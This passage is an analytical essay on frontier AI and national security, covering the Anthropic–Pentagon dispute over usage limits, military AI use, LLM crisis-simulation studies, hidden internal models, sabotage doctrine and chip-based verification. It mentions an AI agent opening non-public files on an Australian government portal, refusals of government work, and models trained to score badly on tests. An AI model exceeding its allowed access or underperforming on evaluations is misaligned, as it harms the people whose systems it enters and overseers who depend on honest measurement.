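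The paper replies that attackers' tools are improving quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one from eighteen months earlier. This is a reasonable argument that access to frontier models will matter more in future, but it doesn't show when. It is a much better reason to pay for a cheap fallback now than to spend billions on a national frontier model.

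The June suspension may have been an exception, since it was short and Washington is under strong commercial pressure not to repeat it. The paper, written in August, predicted that a government that had used such a power once would tend to use it again. The September request about AISI was milder than the June order, but it was another case of Washington deciding what an ally could have. The October reversal shows that allies can sometimes change Washington's mind.

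Allies that depend on American models may build their own before they are ever denied access. The possibility of the United States denying them GPS, its satellite navigation system, helped persuade European governments to build their own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. But a frontier model can fall behind within months, while navigation satellites stay useful for years, so Europe would need to replace its own equivalent of Mythos almost as soon as it was ready.

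## Military use and the limits developers set on it

The United States can cut its allies off from American models, but its own armed forces also depend on companies they don't control. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over whether a developer may limit what soldiers and intelligence officers do with its model. Much of the case depended on how much control a developer keeps once its model is running inside a military system.

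### From contract to combat

Militaries gain access to general-purpose models through contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic may have received much less.

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, before the agreement. Late that year, Anthropic and Palantir, a company that makes data software for governments, began offering it to them on Amazon's cloud (Wei and Shu, 2026, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*). From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

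Classified work requires an approved supplier and approved computers. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. The company was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

A contractor can connect a model to the data and programs that officers already use through a platform such as Palantir's Maven Smart System. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* describes Maven as software for battlefield analysis and decision-making that can help identify targets.

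By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, support offensive cyber operations and help with some intelligence collection. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an opinion from the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes a more extreme possibility, in which Claude could identify a military target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike itself.

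Little is public about how Claude has been used in combat, and the reports cited here do not show that it chose a target. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, even after talks with the company had collapsed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites reports that AI helped select targets for the American air strikes on Iran. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the US military acknowledged using "advanced AI tools" but said that humans made the final decisions.

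### Where a usage policy can bind

For the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic trains the model to refuse some requests, runs safeguards that can intervene while someone is using it, and makes customers accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, those safeguards can't block anything and only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

| Step | What the developer can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
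| Training | Make the model refuse certain tasks wherever it runs | Teach it to recognise every prohibited purpose |
| Contract | Set permitted uses, or decline to sell | Make users comply |
| Classified hosting | Offer or withhold new versions | Watch use or intervene |
| Integration | Bind the contractor to the same terms | Check how the contractor's software uses the answers |
| Military task | Complain if it learns of a breach | Stop the task |

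The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's usage policy was a purely contractual limit. If an officer broke it, Anthropic would probably find out only from the press or a contractor.

Training a model to refuse certain requests still works on a classified server, but it is an imprecise way to enforce a rule about purpose. A request to find links between telephone records may look the same to the model whether the people involved are foreign agents or ordinary Americans. A contractor's software could also divide a prohibited job into small tasks that each look harmless.

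Wei and Shu describe five ways in which a supplier can still influence a military customer:

- building restrictions into the model or its terms of service
- changing the model's behaviour through an update
- threatening to withdraw the service
- keeping information that the customer would need to understand a refusal
- getting staff used to working within the product's limits

None of these requires bad intent. To reduce the influence, Wei and Shu propose putting commercial models behind state-owned software that would choose which model gets each task, record what happened and require human approval before any action. If one supplier changed its policy, officers could switch to another model.

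The proposal is conceptual, and Wei and Shu didn't test it. It would protect an army well against a single difficult supplier, but less well if every good model refused the same task. It also doesn't solve Anthropic's problem, because state-owned software would give the Pentagon better records of how it used Claude without giving Anthropic access to them.

### How the dispute developed

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

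From December 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since governments don't normally force companies to supply products they consider dangerous.

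Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some of them. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. On 3 March he issued a formal determination, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

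Hegseth had relied on two laws for the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). In June, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI, but his administration kept defending the designation in court.

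### Two rulings on the same facts

Anthropic won in California on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why officials acted, according to the court | To make an example of a critic | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
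| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. The 2018 Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the whole definition to hostile acts. The majority replied that people can manipulate things without meaning harm, and that the Act is about what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. On this reading, training Claude to refuse a task can count as manipulation.

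Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she warned that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

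Her reading seems more natural. Every developer trains its models to refuse something, so the majority's reading would let the Pentagon apply the label to almost any of them. The Act also requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but these limits are fairly weak in practice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour and required only that his determination be reasonable.

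The courts disagreed about motive, which the wording can't explain. Judge Rita Lin in California pointed out that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation and told Anthropic "we are very close here". The government was also discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin thought nobody who feared sabotage would do that. She was also judging Trump's order and the ban on contractors, which were much broader than the decision before the Washington court. That may partly explain why she saw punishment where the other court saw a failed negotiation.

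Both rulings are in force. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own contracts. Contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Two days later the request was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive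 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic wins.

### The case against vendor limits

The government's main argument is that an officer who plans a combat operation around Claude needs to know that it will do the work. If Anthropic writes the limits and can train them into the model, the officer also has to guess how the company interprets them. The D.C. Circuit's majority accepted that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed.

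Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the same case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company supplying a mission-critical system while reserving control over its lawful uses.

A buyer could reasonably worry about this, but the evidence about Claude is weaker than the argument. The government's briefs repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, but the CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court relied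 on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

That reasoning is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic can't enforce its policy by technical means. Anthropic can't change or switch off a copy already running on a classified network. It could train the next version to refuse more, and the Pentagon would find that out only by testing it. The Pentagon could keep the old version, but it would then fall behind.

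The most important factual disagreement concerns a military operation abroad. The majority wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in it. Amodei had said in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation. If Anthropic did bring up its terms during an operation, that would support the government's case much more than the CDC's trouble with refusals does.

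It is also uncertain how models from developers other than Anthropic will behave. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

### The case for them

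Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI makes possible. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended.

The argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic has tested Claude and knows a lot about how it fails, so its view that the model isn't ready for a task deserves some weight. It has no comparable expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should allow, which is a question for Congress and the courts. But a company doesn't need special authority to decline a sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose one.

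The limits might have restricted the Pentagon very little in practice. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides disagreed more about who decides what soldiers should do than about the decisions themselves. The Pentagon might still reject a limit it never expected to reach, because Anthropic could interpret the wording more broadly during a crisis.

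Anthropic's position on weapons has some public support. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and autonomy. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. But respondents did not oppose military AI in general, and a survey can't settle whether a company should be the one to impose the limit.

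Michael has since described the limits more broadly, saying on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record lists only the two bans, so he may have been thinking of the stricter commercial policy. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said the department did not use it for "war activities" or its supply chain.

### What other developers accepted

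Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. OpenAI's published terms make that hard to take at face value.

| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI's principles of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons systems |
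| Other decisions | No further limit reported | No high-stakes automated decisions |
| The company's role | Keeps the two bans even if the use is lawful | Helps to inform decisions rather than making them alone |
| Result | Excluded from Pentagon work | Contracts continue |

The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's list of banned uses even though, on paper, it is the longer one. OpenAI's contracts may define those uses by reference to existing law and policy, and so forbid nothing lawful. That would satisfy Hegseth's January order, and Parnell's statement suggests that the Pentagon would have little trouble with such a clause. Or officials may have tolerated limits from OpenAI that they wouldn't accept from a company they were angry with, which would fit Lin's finding of retaliation. The exact wording of the contracts would largely settle the question, but OpenAI's principles only summarise it.

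OpenAI also says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast. A law would avoid the problem of a vendor limiting the state, because Congress would set the limit. It would also bind every supplier, so a less scrupulous developer would no longer gain an advantage by accepting any use.

Less is public about the terms that Google, xAI and Meta have agreed with the Pentagon. RUSI says Google and OpenAI have both kept largely quiet while seeking their own national-security deals. A developer that stays quiet may have accepted every lawful use or negotiated limits in private.

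### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

Trump issued the memorandum, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026, a week before the export directive against Anthropic. Its stated policy is to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications" (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). Its aims include protecting soldiers, striking more precisely to reduce harm to civilians, and keeping a technical advantage over adversaries.

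The June instruction to national-security agencies bears more directly on vendor limits. It requires them to use several suppliers and keep operational control of their systems, an approach similar to Wei and Shu's idea of replaceable models. An agency that can switch models within a day has little reason to fear one company's terms or to punish the company for them. Agencies that had built their work around Claude in 2025 could not switch that quickly.

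Having several suppliers also weakens developers' limits. If Anthropic refuses a task and the software passes it to another company's model, the refusal only changes which company does the work. A developer's limit then matters only if its competitors adopt the same one, or if its model is much better at that task.

### Open models and foreign armed forces

Armed forces that download open weights, such as DeepSeek's, don't have to negotiate with anyone over how they use the model. Chinese users allegedly put Llama to military use even though its licence prohibited this.

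Military use of open models is hard to document because the developer gets no record of it. A technical paper by military researchers would show that they had experimented with a model, and a purchasing notice would show that a unit wanted one, but neither would show that officers rely on it or that it works well. The allegation about Llama is therefore decent evidence that the Chinese military is interested in such models, but weak evidence of what Chinese forces can do.

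Developers have better records of how a model is used when they host it themselves. One example is the Moonshot customer with suspected links to the Chinese military. RUSI mentions a larger case from late 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available Anthropic model, along with its own supporting software, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A state-sponsored group isn't necessarily part of the armed forces, and the account comes from Anthropic, which has reasons to stress Chinese misuse. Still, Anthropic could see the activity on its own servers, which Meta couldn't do when others ran Llama on theirs.

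Investigators find hosted use more easily than use of models run locally, so this evidence does not show that Chinese forces prefer hosted American models. An army that cares about secrecy would rather run a model on its own computers. China's open models also give its armed forces good alternatives to Claude and Llama.

Supporters of the Pentagon could fairly say that American usage policies restrain American forces more than Chinese ones, but how much this matters depends on what the policy bans. A ban on surveilling Americans doesn't weaken the United States against China, while a ban on autonomous weapons might, if such weapons worked and China fielded them first. If Anthropic is right that Claude can't operate such weapons reliably, though, lifting the ban would give the United States an unreliable weapon.

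### Models in simulated crises

Researchers have used simulated crises to study how models would behave in real ones. Earlier studies mostly had models play war games against each other. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) summarises their main finding as being that models often tend to escalate and are less predictable than humans. These games develop in complicated ways, so it is hard to tell what made a model escalate.

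Chupilkin used a simpler test. He cast the model as the leader of a nuclear-armed power and gave it a plan for military action in one of five situations, including a preventive attack on a sanctioned country and a landing on a breakaway island. Each description also set seven factors to high or low:

- the chance of a quick victory
- support at home
- international condemnation
- the attacker's own casualties
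- civilian deaths
- economic damage
- whether the opportunity was about to pass

Seven factors with two settings each give 128 combinations, so the five situations produced 640 descriptions. Chupilkin gave the model each description 100 times, for 64,000 answers. The model had to answer with a number from 0 (definitely don't invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave an average score of 34.9, with about a fifth of its answers above 50. High domestic support raised the score by 25.6 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by 22.9. If these effects are additive, the average is about 59 when support and the chance of victory are both high, and 11 when both are low. Each negative consequence lowered the score by roughly 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths lowered it least. A closing window of opportunity usually made no significant difference.

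Chupilkin repeated the experiment with four other models and found that the main influences were very consistent, but the average scores differed widely, with GPT-4o at 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 39.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also became less willing to intervene when victory was likely, while the other models became more willing.

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini may be the most useful result for armed forces. The two models come from the same company and have nearly the same name, but one scored about 33 points higher on willingness to invade. A supplier that replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change the advice officers get. Armed forces have good reason to test each new version before using it for planning, whatever the supplier's usage policy.

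The scores are not reliable predictions of what a model would do in a real command. The models were already fairly old by 2026, and none was a version built for defence customers. Each answered a single question with no opponent, no new information and no chance to ask for advice, and its score did not commit anyone to act. Real staff are also more likely to ask a model to summarise reports or compare plans than to ask whether to start a war.

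The wording of the experiment is also a problem. As printed, the closing question in every situation is whether to invade "Country B", but in one situation Country B is a friendly island that has asked for help against an invader. That situation got the highest average score, 43.4, probably because the model took the question to be about helping. If so, the score doesn't measure quite the same thing as the others.

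The experiment may still be relevant to real use. A planning tool that gives too little weight to civilian deaths could put a plan that would kill many civilians at the top of its list, and a tired officer might not look much further. Jungherr and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who monitor automated systems can lose track of the situation and find it harder to intervene. The human who makes the final decision is a weaker safeguard if the software has already chosen the options.

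To learn more, researchers would need to test the models that armed forces use, with officers making the decisions and a comparison group working without AI. The Pentagon is best placed to run this test, but it would have obvious reasons not to publish the result.

### Whether rivals have changed course

A rival country's military planners would probably learn more from a model's use in war than from any benchmark score. It is much harder to establish whether those lessons lead them to buy different weapons or rewrite their doctrine, because armed forces seldom publish their reasons.

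The clearest examples of purchases come from allies. On 27 November 2026, Poland signed a five-year deal for Palantir's Maven Smart System, worth about $300 million according to the Polish defence minister. He argued that no European supplier offered the same capabilities and that buying Maven would bring Poland closer to NATO, whose operational command already uses it. American and allied use therefore influenced this purchase by making the system the standard choice.

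Poland will keep the servers and data, and the minister said it would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone points out that this does not settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave in the third year. Other allies are trying to avoid the same dependence. France said in June that its domestic intelligence service would replace Palantir with a French supplier. The British group planning a national model includes defence companies such as BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK.

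The best precedent for how China might react is still its military researchers' response to AlphaGo, which had no military purpose. This suggests that a rival may react to a capability well before anyone deploys it in a war. The effect of a deployment is therefore hard to isolate, because a Chinese programme that appears after the Iran strikes may have started years earlier.

Better evidence would be a budget or doctrine document that cites the American system, or a purchase that Chinese officials sped up soon after the system's use became known. Chen Yixin's warning in September about American cyber models is weaker evidence, because he is not a military commander and was describing a threat rather than announcing a purchase.

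Public opinion could make it easier for governments to respond to a rival's military AI. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as risky tended to support military AI slightly more, contrary to what the researchers had expected. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity. A government that pointed to a rival's use of AI might therefore find voters willing to pay for its own, whether or not the rival's system had worked.

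## Models kept for internal use

A rival government may react to an American model before any soldier, customer or partner has used it. The developer's staff can use an internal model to find software flaws, do scientific research and help build the next model, and other governments have to guess how capable it is.

### How a hidden model can widen a lead

AI systems already help to develop their successors, and Patell and Guest note that a small initial lead might grow into a much larger one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its closest rival, and its newest model, which nobody outside the company can use, makes its research 50% faster. Over the next year it does work that would previously have taken eighteen months, while the rival does twelve months' worth, so its lead doubles to a year. If the developer releases nothing in that time, the published estimates of the capability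 lag may even show the rival catching up, because they compare only models that outsiders have been able to test.

The 50% figure is invented, and the real one could be much lower if chip supply or the speed of experiments is the main limit on research. A company that keeps a model secret also gives up revenue, customer feedback and independent testing. A developer would probably not keep its best model entirely internal for long unless the model was very useful for research or too dangerous to sell.

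The developer's own government may know little more about such a model than rival governments do, because a model that never launches might never enter the American pre-release review. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that companies tell the government before they begin a frontier training run, and that they might eventually need approval for it. The paper argued that a dangerous model can do harm or be stolen before anyone reviews it for release.

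Complete secrecy is also hard to achieve. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is enough to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not the best state intelligence services. Companies may have improved since. If they haven't, a rival's spies could know a good deal about a model the public has never heard of, though perhaps only in fragments that are easy to misread.

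### From guesswork to a preventive attack

The extreme fear is that a state with much better AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way by every means of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest call it "trampling" when a state uses such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. A government that expects to be trampled may prefer to attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war.

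A simple calculation shows how secrecy can affect a rival's decision to attack. Suppose the rival's planners see a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States is about to get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use the advantage to end their country's independence. Multiplying these gives a 10% risk. If attacking American data centres would remove four fifths of that risk, the attack has an expected benefit of 0.08, where the loss of independence counts as 1. The planners should attack if the expected harm to their country, including from retaliation, is below 0.08 on the same scale. I will assume it is 0.06, which makes an attack worthwhile.

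Suppose the planners know so little about American laboratories that the second chance could be anything from 10% to 90%. If they average over that range, they still get 50%, and their decision doesn't change. But military planners often prepare for the worst. If they use 90% instead, the risk rises from 10% to 18%, and they would attack even at more than twice the assumed cost.

Secrecy can also discourage an attack. If the planners suspect that copies of the model are stored in places they can't find, they may expect an attack to remove only two fifths of the risk. At the original risk of 10%, that reduction is worth 0.04, which is less than the attacker would lose by attacking. Hiding a model makes it both more frightening and harder to destroy, and it isn't obvious which of these has the stronger effect on the decision to attack.

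A state that expects to be much weaker next year has a reason to act now instead of waiting for better information, as it sensibly could if the balance of power were stable. Any promise it receives today may be worthless once the other side no longer needs to keep it. Patell and Guest cite Powell (2006), who showed that bargaining can break down in this way even if both sides know everything about each other. More openness about internal models would therefore reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but a state that correctly expected to fall behind would still have a motive to attack.

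Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Patell and Guest place Burdette and colleagues at the low end and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. They also cite Coates, who finds a decisive advantage unlikely even for the only country with powerful AI, because it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. That seems right to me about today's models, but it is less reassuring about the risk of an attack, which depends on what the rival believes.

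### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, tried to turn this danger into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They called their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They thought the AI superpowers were already in this position, since such projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

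If every government believes the threat, none should start a project it expects to lose. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a project before it succeeds. This works only if a rival can notice the project in time, know whose it is, and stop it without starting a war, and if both sides recognise the same line that a project must not cross.

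Very large training runs are hard to hide. Belfield estimated that the biggest run possible by 2030 would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Secret research with a finished model is much easier to hide, because the model can run in the same buildings as ordinary customer work. Rivals might not detect a breakthrough in methods at all. Defenders of MAIM can reply that detection needn't be perfect, since even a fair chance of being caught may deter a government. But rivals with poor information will also sometimes mistake other projects for bids for dominance, and may sabotage them.

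**Attribution.** The saboteur has to know whether its target is a government programme or a company acting alone, and the victim has to understand who attacked and why. A covert attack on a training run may look like a bug, in which case it delays the project but deters nobody. If the saboteur announces the attack, the warning is clear, but the victim's leaders will be under much more pressure to retaliate.

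**Thresholds.** It is fairly obvious when a country has used a nuclear weapon, but AI improves in many small steps, and a laboratory that hands a little more of its research to AI each month never clearly crosses a line. A precise limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, would let a developer stop just below it and make progress in other ways. A vague limit would leave each side to decide for itself when the other had gone too far.

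I find limiting escalation the hardest condition to meet. A government might tolerate a cyberattack that spoiled a month of training. But it could then spread the work over more sites and guard it better, and the next attack would have to be more violent to do the same damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested agreeing on an escalation ladder in advance and building data centres far from cities. That would save lives, but a missile strike on a remote American data centre would still be an attack on the United States. Destroying the building also wouldn't destroy a model if the developer had stored the weights elsewhere.

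The main reply to these criticisms is that the alternatives are worse. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), whom Patell and Guest quote, argue that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If they are right, some threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone likes the doctrine, and both sides would be better off knowing the rules.

I agree that the threat is real, but I doubt it would be stable. It is most credible against a huge, unfinished training run and much less credible against a finished model that its developer is quietly using, since sabotage may no longer make a lasting difference by then. MAIM could even encourage secrecy, because a developer that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its work.

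### Promising not to use an advantage

Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could earn its rivals' trust. Their alternative, which they call restraint, is for the United States to show that it wouldn't threaten another country's survival even if its AI allowed it to. They claim only that this option deserves comparison with the others, not that it is the best.

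But a country planning to dominate its rivals would make the same promise. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to any American government, and that an aggressive one could gain a further 50 by dominating its rivals later. A peaceful government would give up as much as 10 to be believed, while an aggressive one would give up as much as 60. The aggressive government would therefore make any upfront sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so making the sacrifice doesn't prove that a government is peaceful.

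A penalty works better if it falls only on a government that breaks its promise. If the United States would lose something worth more than 50 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive government would do better to keep it. But the penalty would have to be enormous, and powerful AI might raise the gain from breaking the promise above it. If economic growth raised that gain from 50 to 500, a penalty of 60 would no longer deter anyone. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

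They also describe a type shift problem, in which intentions change. A rival may believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how unprecedented power would change either president.

The table lists their main proposals. Some of the costs are my own reading of what the measure would involve.

| Measure | Cost to the United States | Why a rival might not believe it |
|---|---|---|
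| Regular diplomatic talks | Very little | Anyone can make reassuring statements |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave | Training effort, and perhaps some refusals of useful work | Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training |
| Senior officials with a record of restraint | A smaller choice of candidates | Officials leave or change their minds |
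| More congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes | Less secrecy | The rival still can't see into the programmes |
| Consultation of Congress before any first strike | Less freedom for the president | A short or covert operation might fall outside the law |
| Chips kept abroad as collateral | Control over valuable equipment | The United States might seize them back or no longer need them |
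| Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Research on unproven technology, and the loss of an offensive option | The rival would have to check that the lock works |

One idea is for the United States to offer AI chips as collateral. It would put a large number of them in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely and remain useful, which avoids the usual problem of when to return a deposit. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

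Several of the measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon announced special rules for weapons designed by AI, rivals might reasonably conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon. Public promises are credible partly because voters would punish a leader who broke them, but it's far from clear that American voters would do so if the promise was to an adversary and the United States gained from breaking it.

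Some people will object that reassuring an adversary is a concession. Patell and Guest reply that avoiding a war with a nuclear power is plainly in America's own interest, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning. I think this is convincing, provided the measures don't leave the country worse defended.

Their case is strongest when the rival is unsure whether the United States would trample it. In the earlier example, the planners put that chance at 40%. If a package of measures lowered it to 20%, the overall risk would fall from 10% to 5%, and an attack that removed four fifths of that risk would be worth 0.04, less than its cost of 0.06. The planners would not have to trust the United States completely. The promise might not have to be permanent either, because the rival may expect to catch up.

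Most of these measures bind officials and soldiers, but a private company may be running the model in a laboratory that officials have barely inspected. A government can't credibly promise how a model will be used if it doesn't know that the model exists.

### What chips could and couldn't prove

For rivals to believe what a state says about its hidden models, the state has to prove that the models they know about are as harmless as it claims and that it has no others. Inspectors could check both claims by looking at everything, but that would reveal how to build the models.

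*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chips themselves for some of the checking. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. That processor could sign a statement about what the chip had done without revealing the details. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret signing key. The design would be public so that rival states could examine it.

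| Subject | What the hardware could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Roughly where each equipped chip is | Where any chips without the hardware are |
| Training | That a model used less computing than an agreed limit | Whether better methods got more out of the same computing |
| Capabilities | A model's score on an agreed test, without revealing the model | Whether the developer trained it to do badly, and what the test missed |
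| Deployment | That the model can run only on approved chips | What people do with the inventions it helps them make |

The last row matters most for internal use. A state might prove that a model runs only in civilian data centres, but if scientists there use it to design a new material or a better drone, the results can be used elsewhere without the model. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be very hard to guarantee that nobody could replace a verified chip in a military drone after a war began.

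Simpler checks could start sooner. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a known data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for. If 1% of the chips were secretly busy and all of them failed the test, testing 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

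That result is impressive, but it covers only data centres that the auditor knows about, and the sealed chips have the same limit. To rule out a secret data centre, states would have to track chips from the factory. Belfield thinks this is more feasible than it sounds, because many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, fewer than make any of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with. But he assumes that progress will keep depending on vast amounts of computing. If a small or scattered cluster could train a dangerous model, tracking the largest clusters wouldn't be enough.

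Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is possible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. For now, a state that wanted to prove what its laboratories were doing would have to rely mostly on human inspectors and its rivals' intelligence gathering.

### An American agent on an Australian portal

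This problem can arise before superintelligence. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. Australia is a close ally of the United States, so a military response was unlikely. If the agent had opened files in a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide quickly whether an American intelligence agency had sent it.

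A model kept for internal use can still have effects outside the company. If it runs as an agent with an internet connection, it can reach foreign computers during internal tests, just as it could after a public launch.

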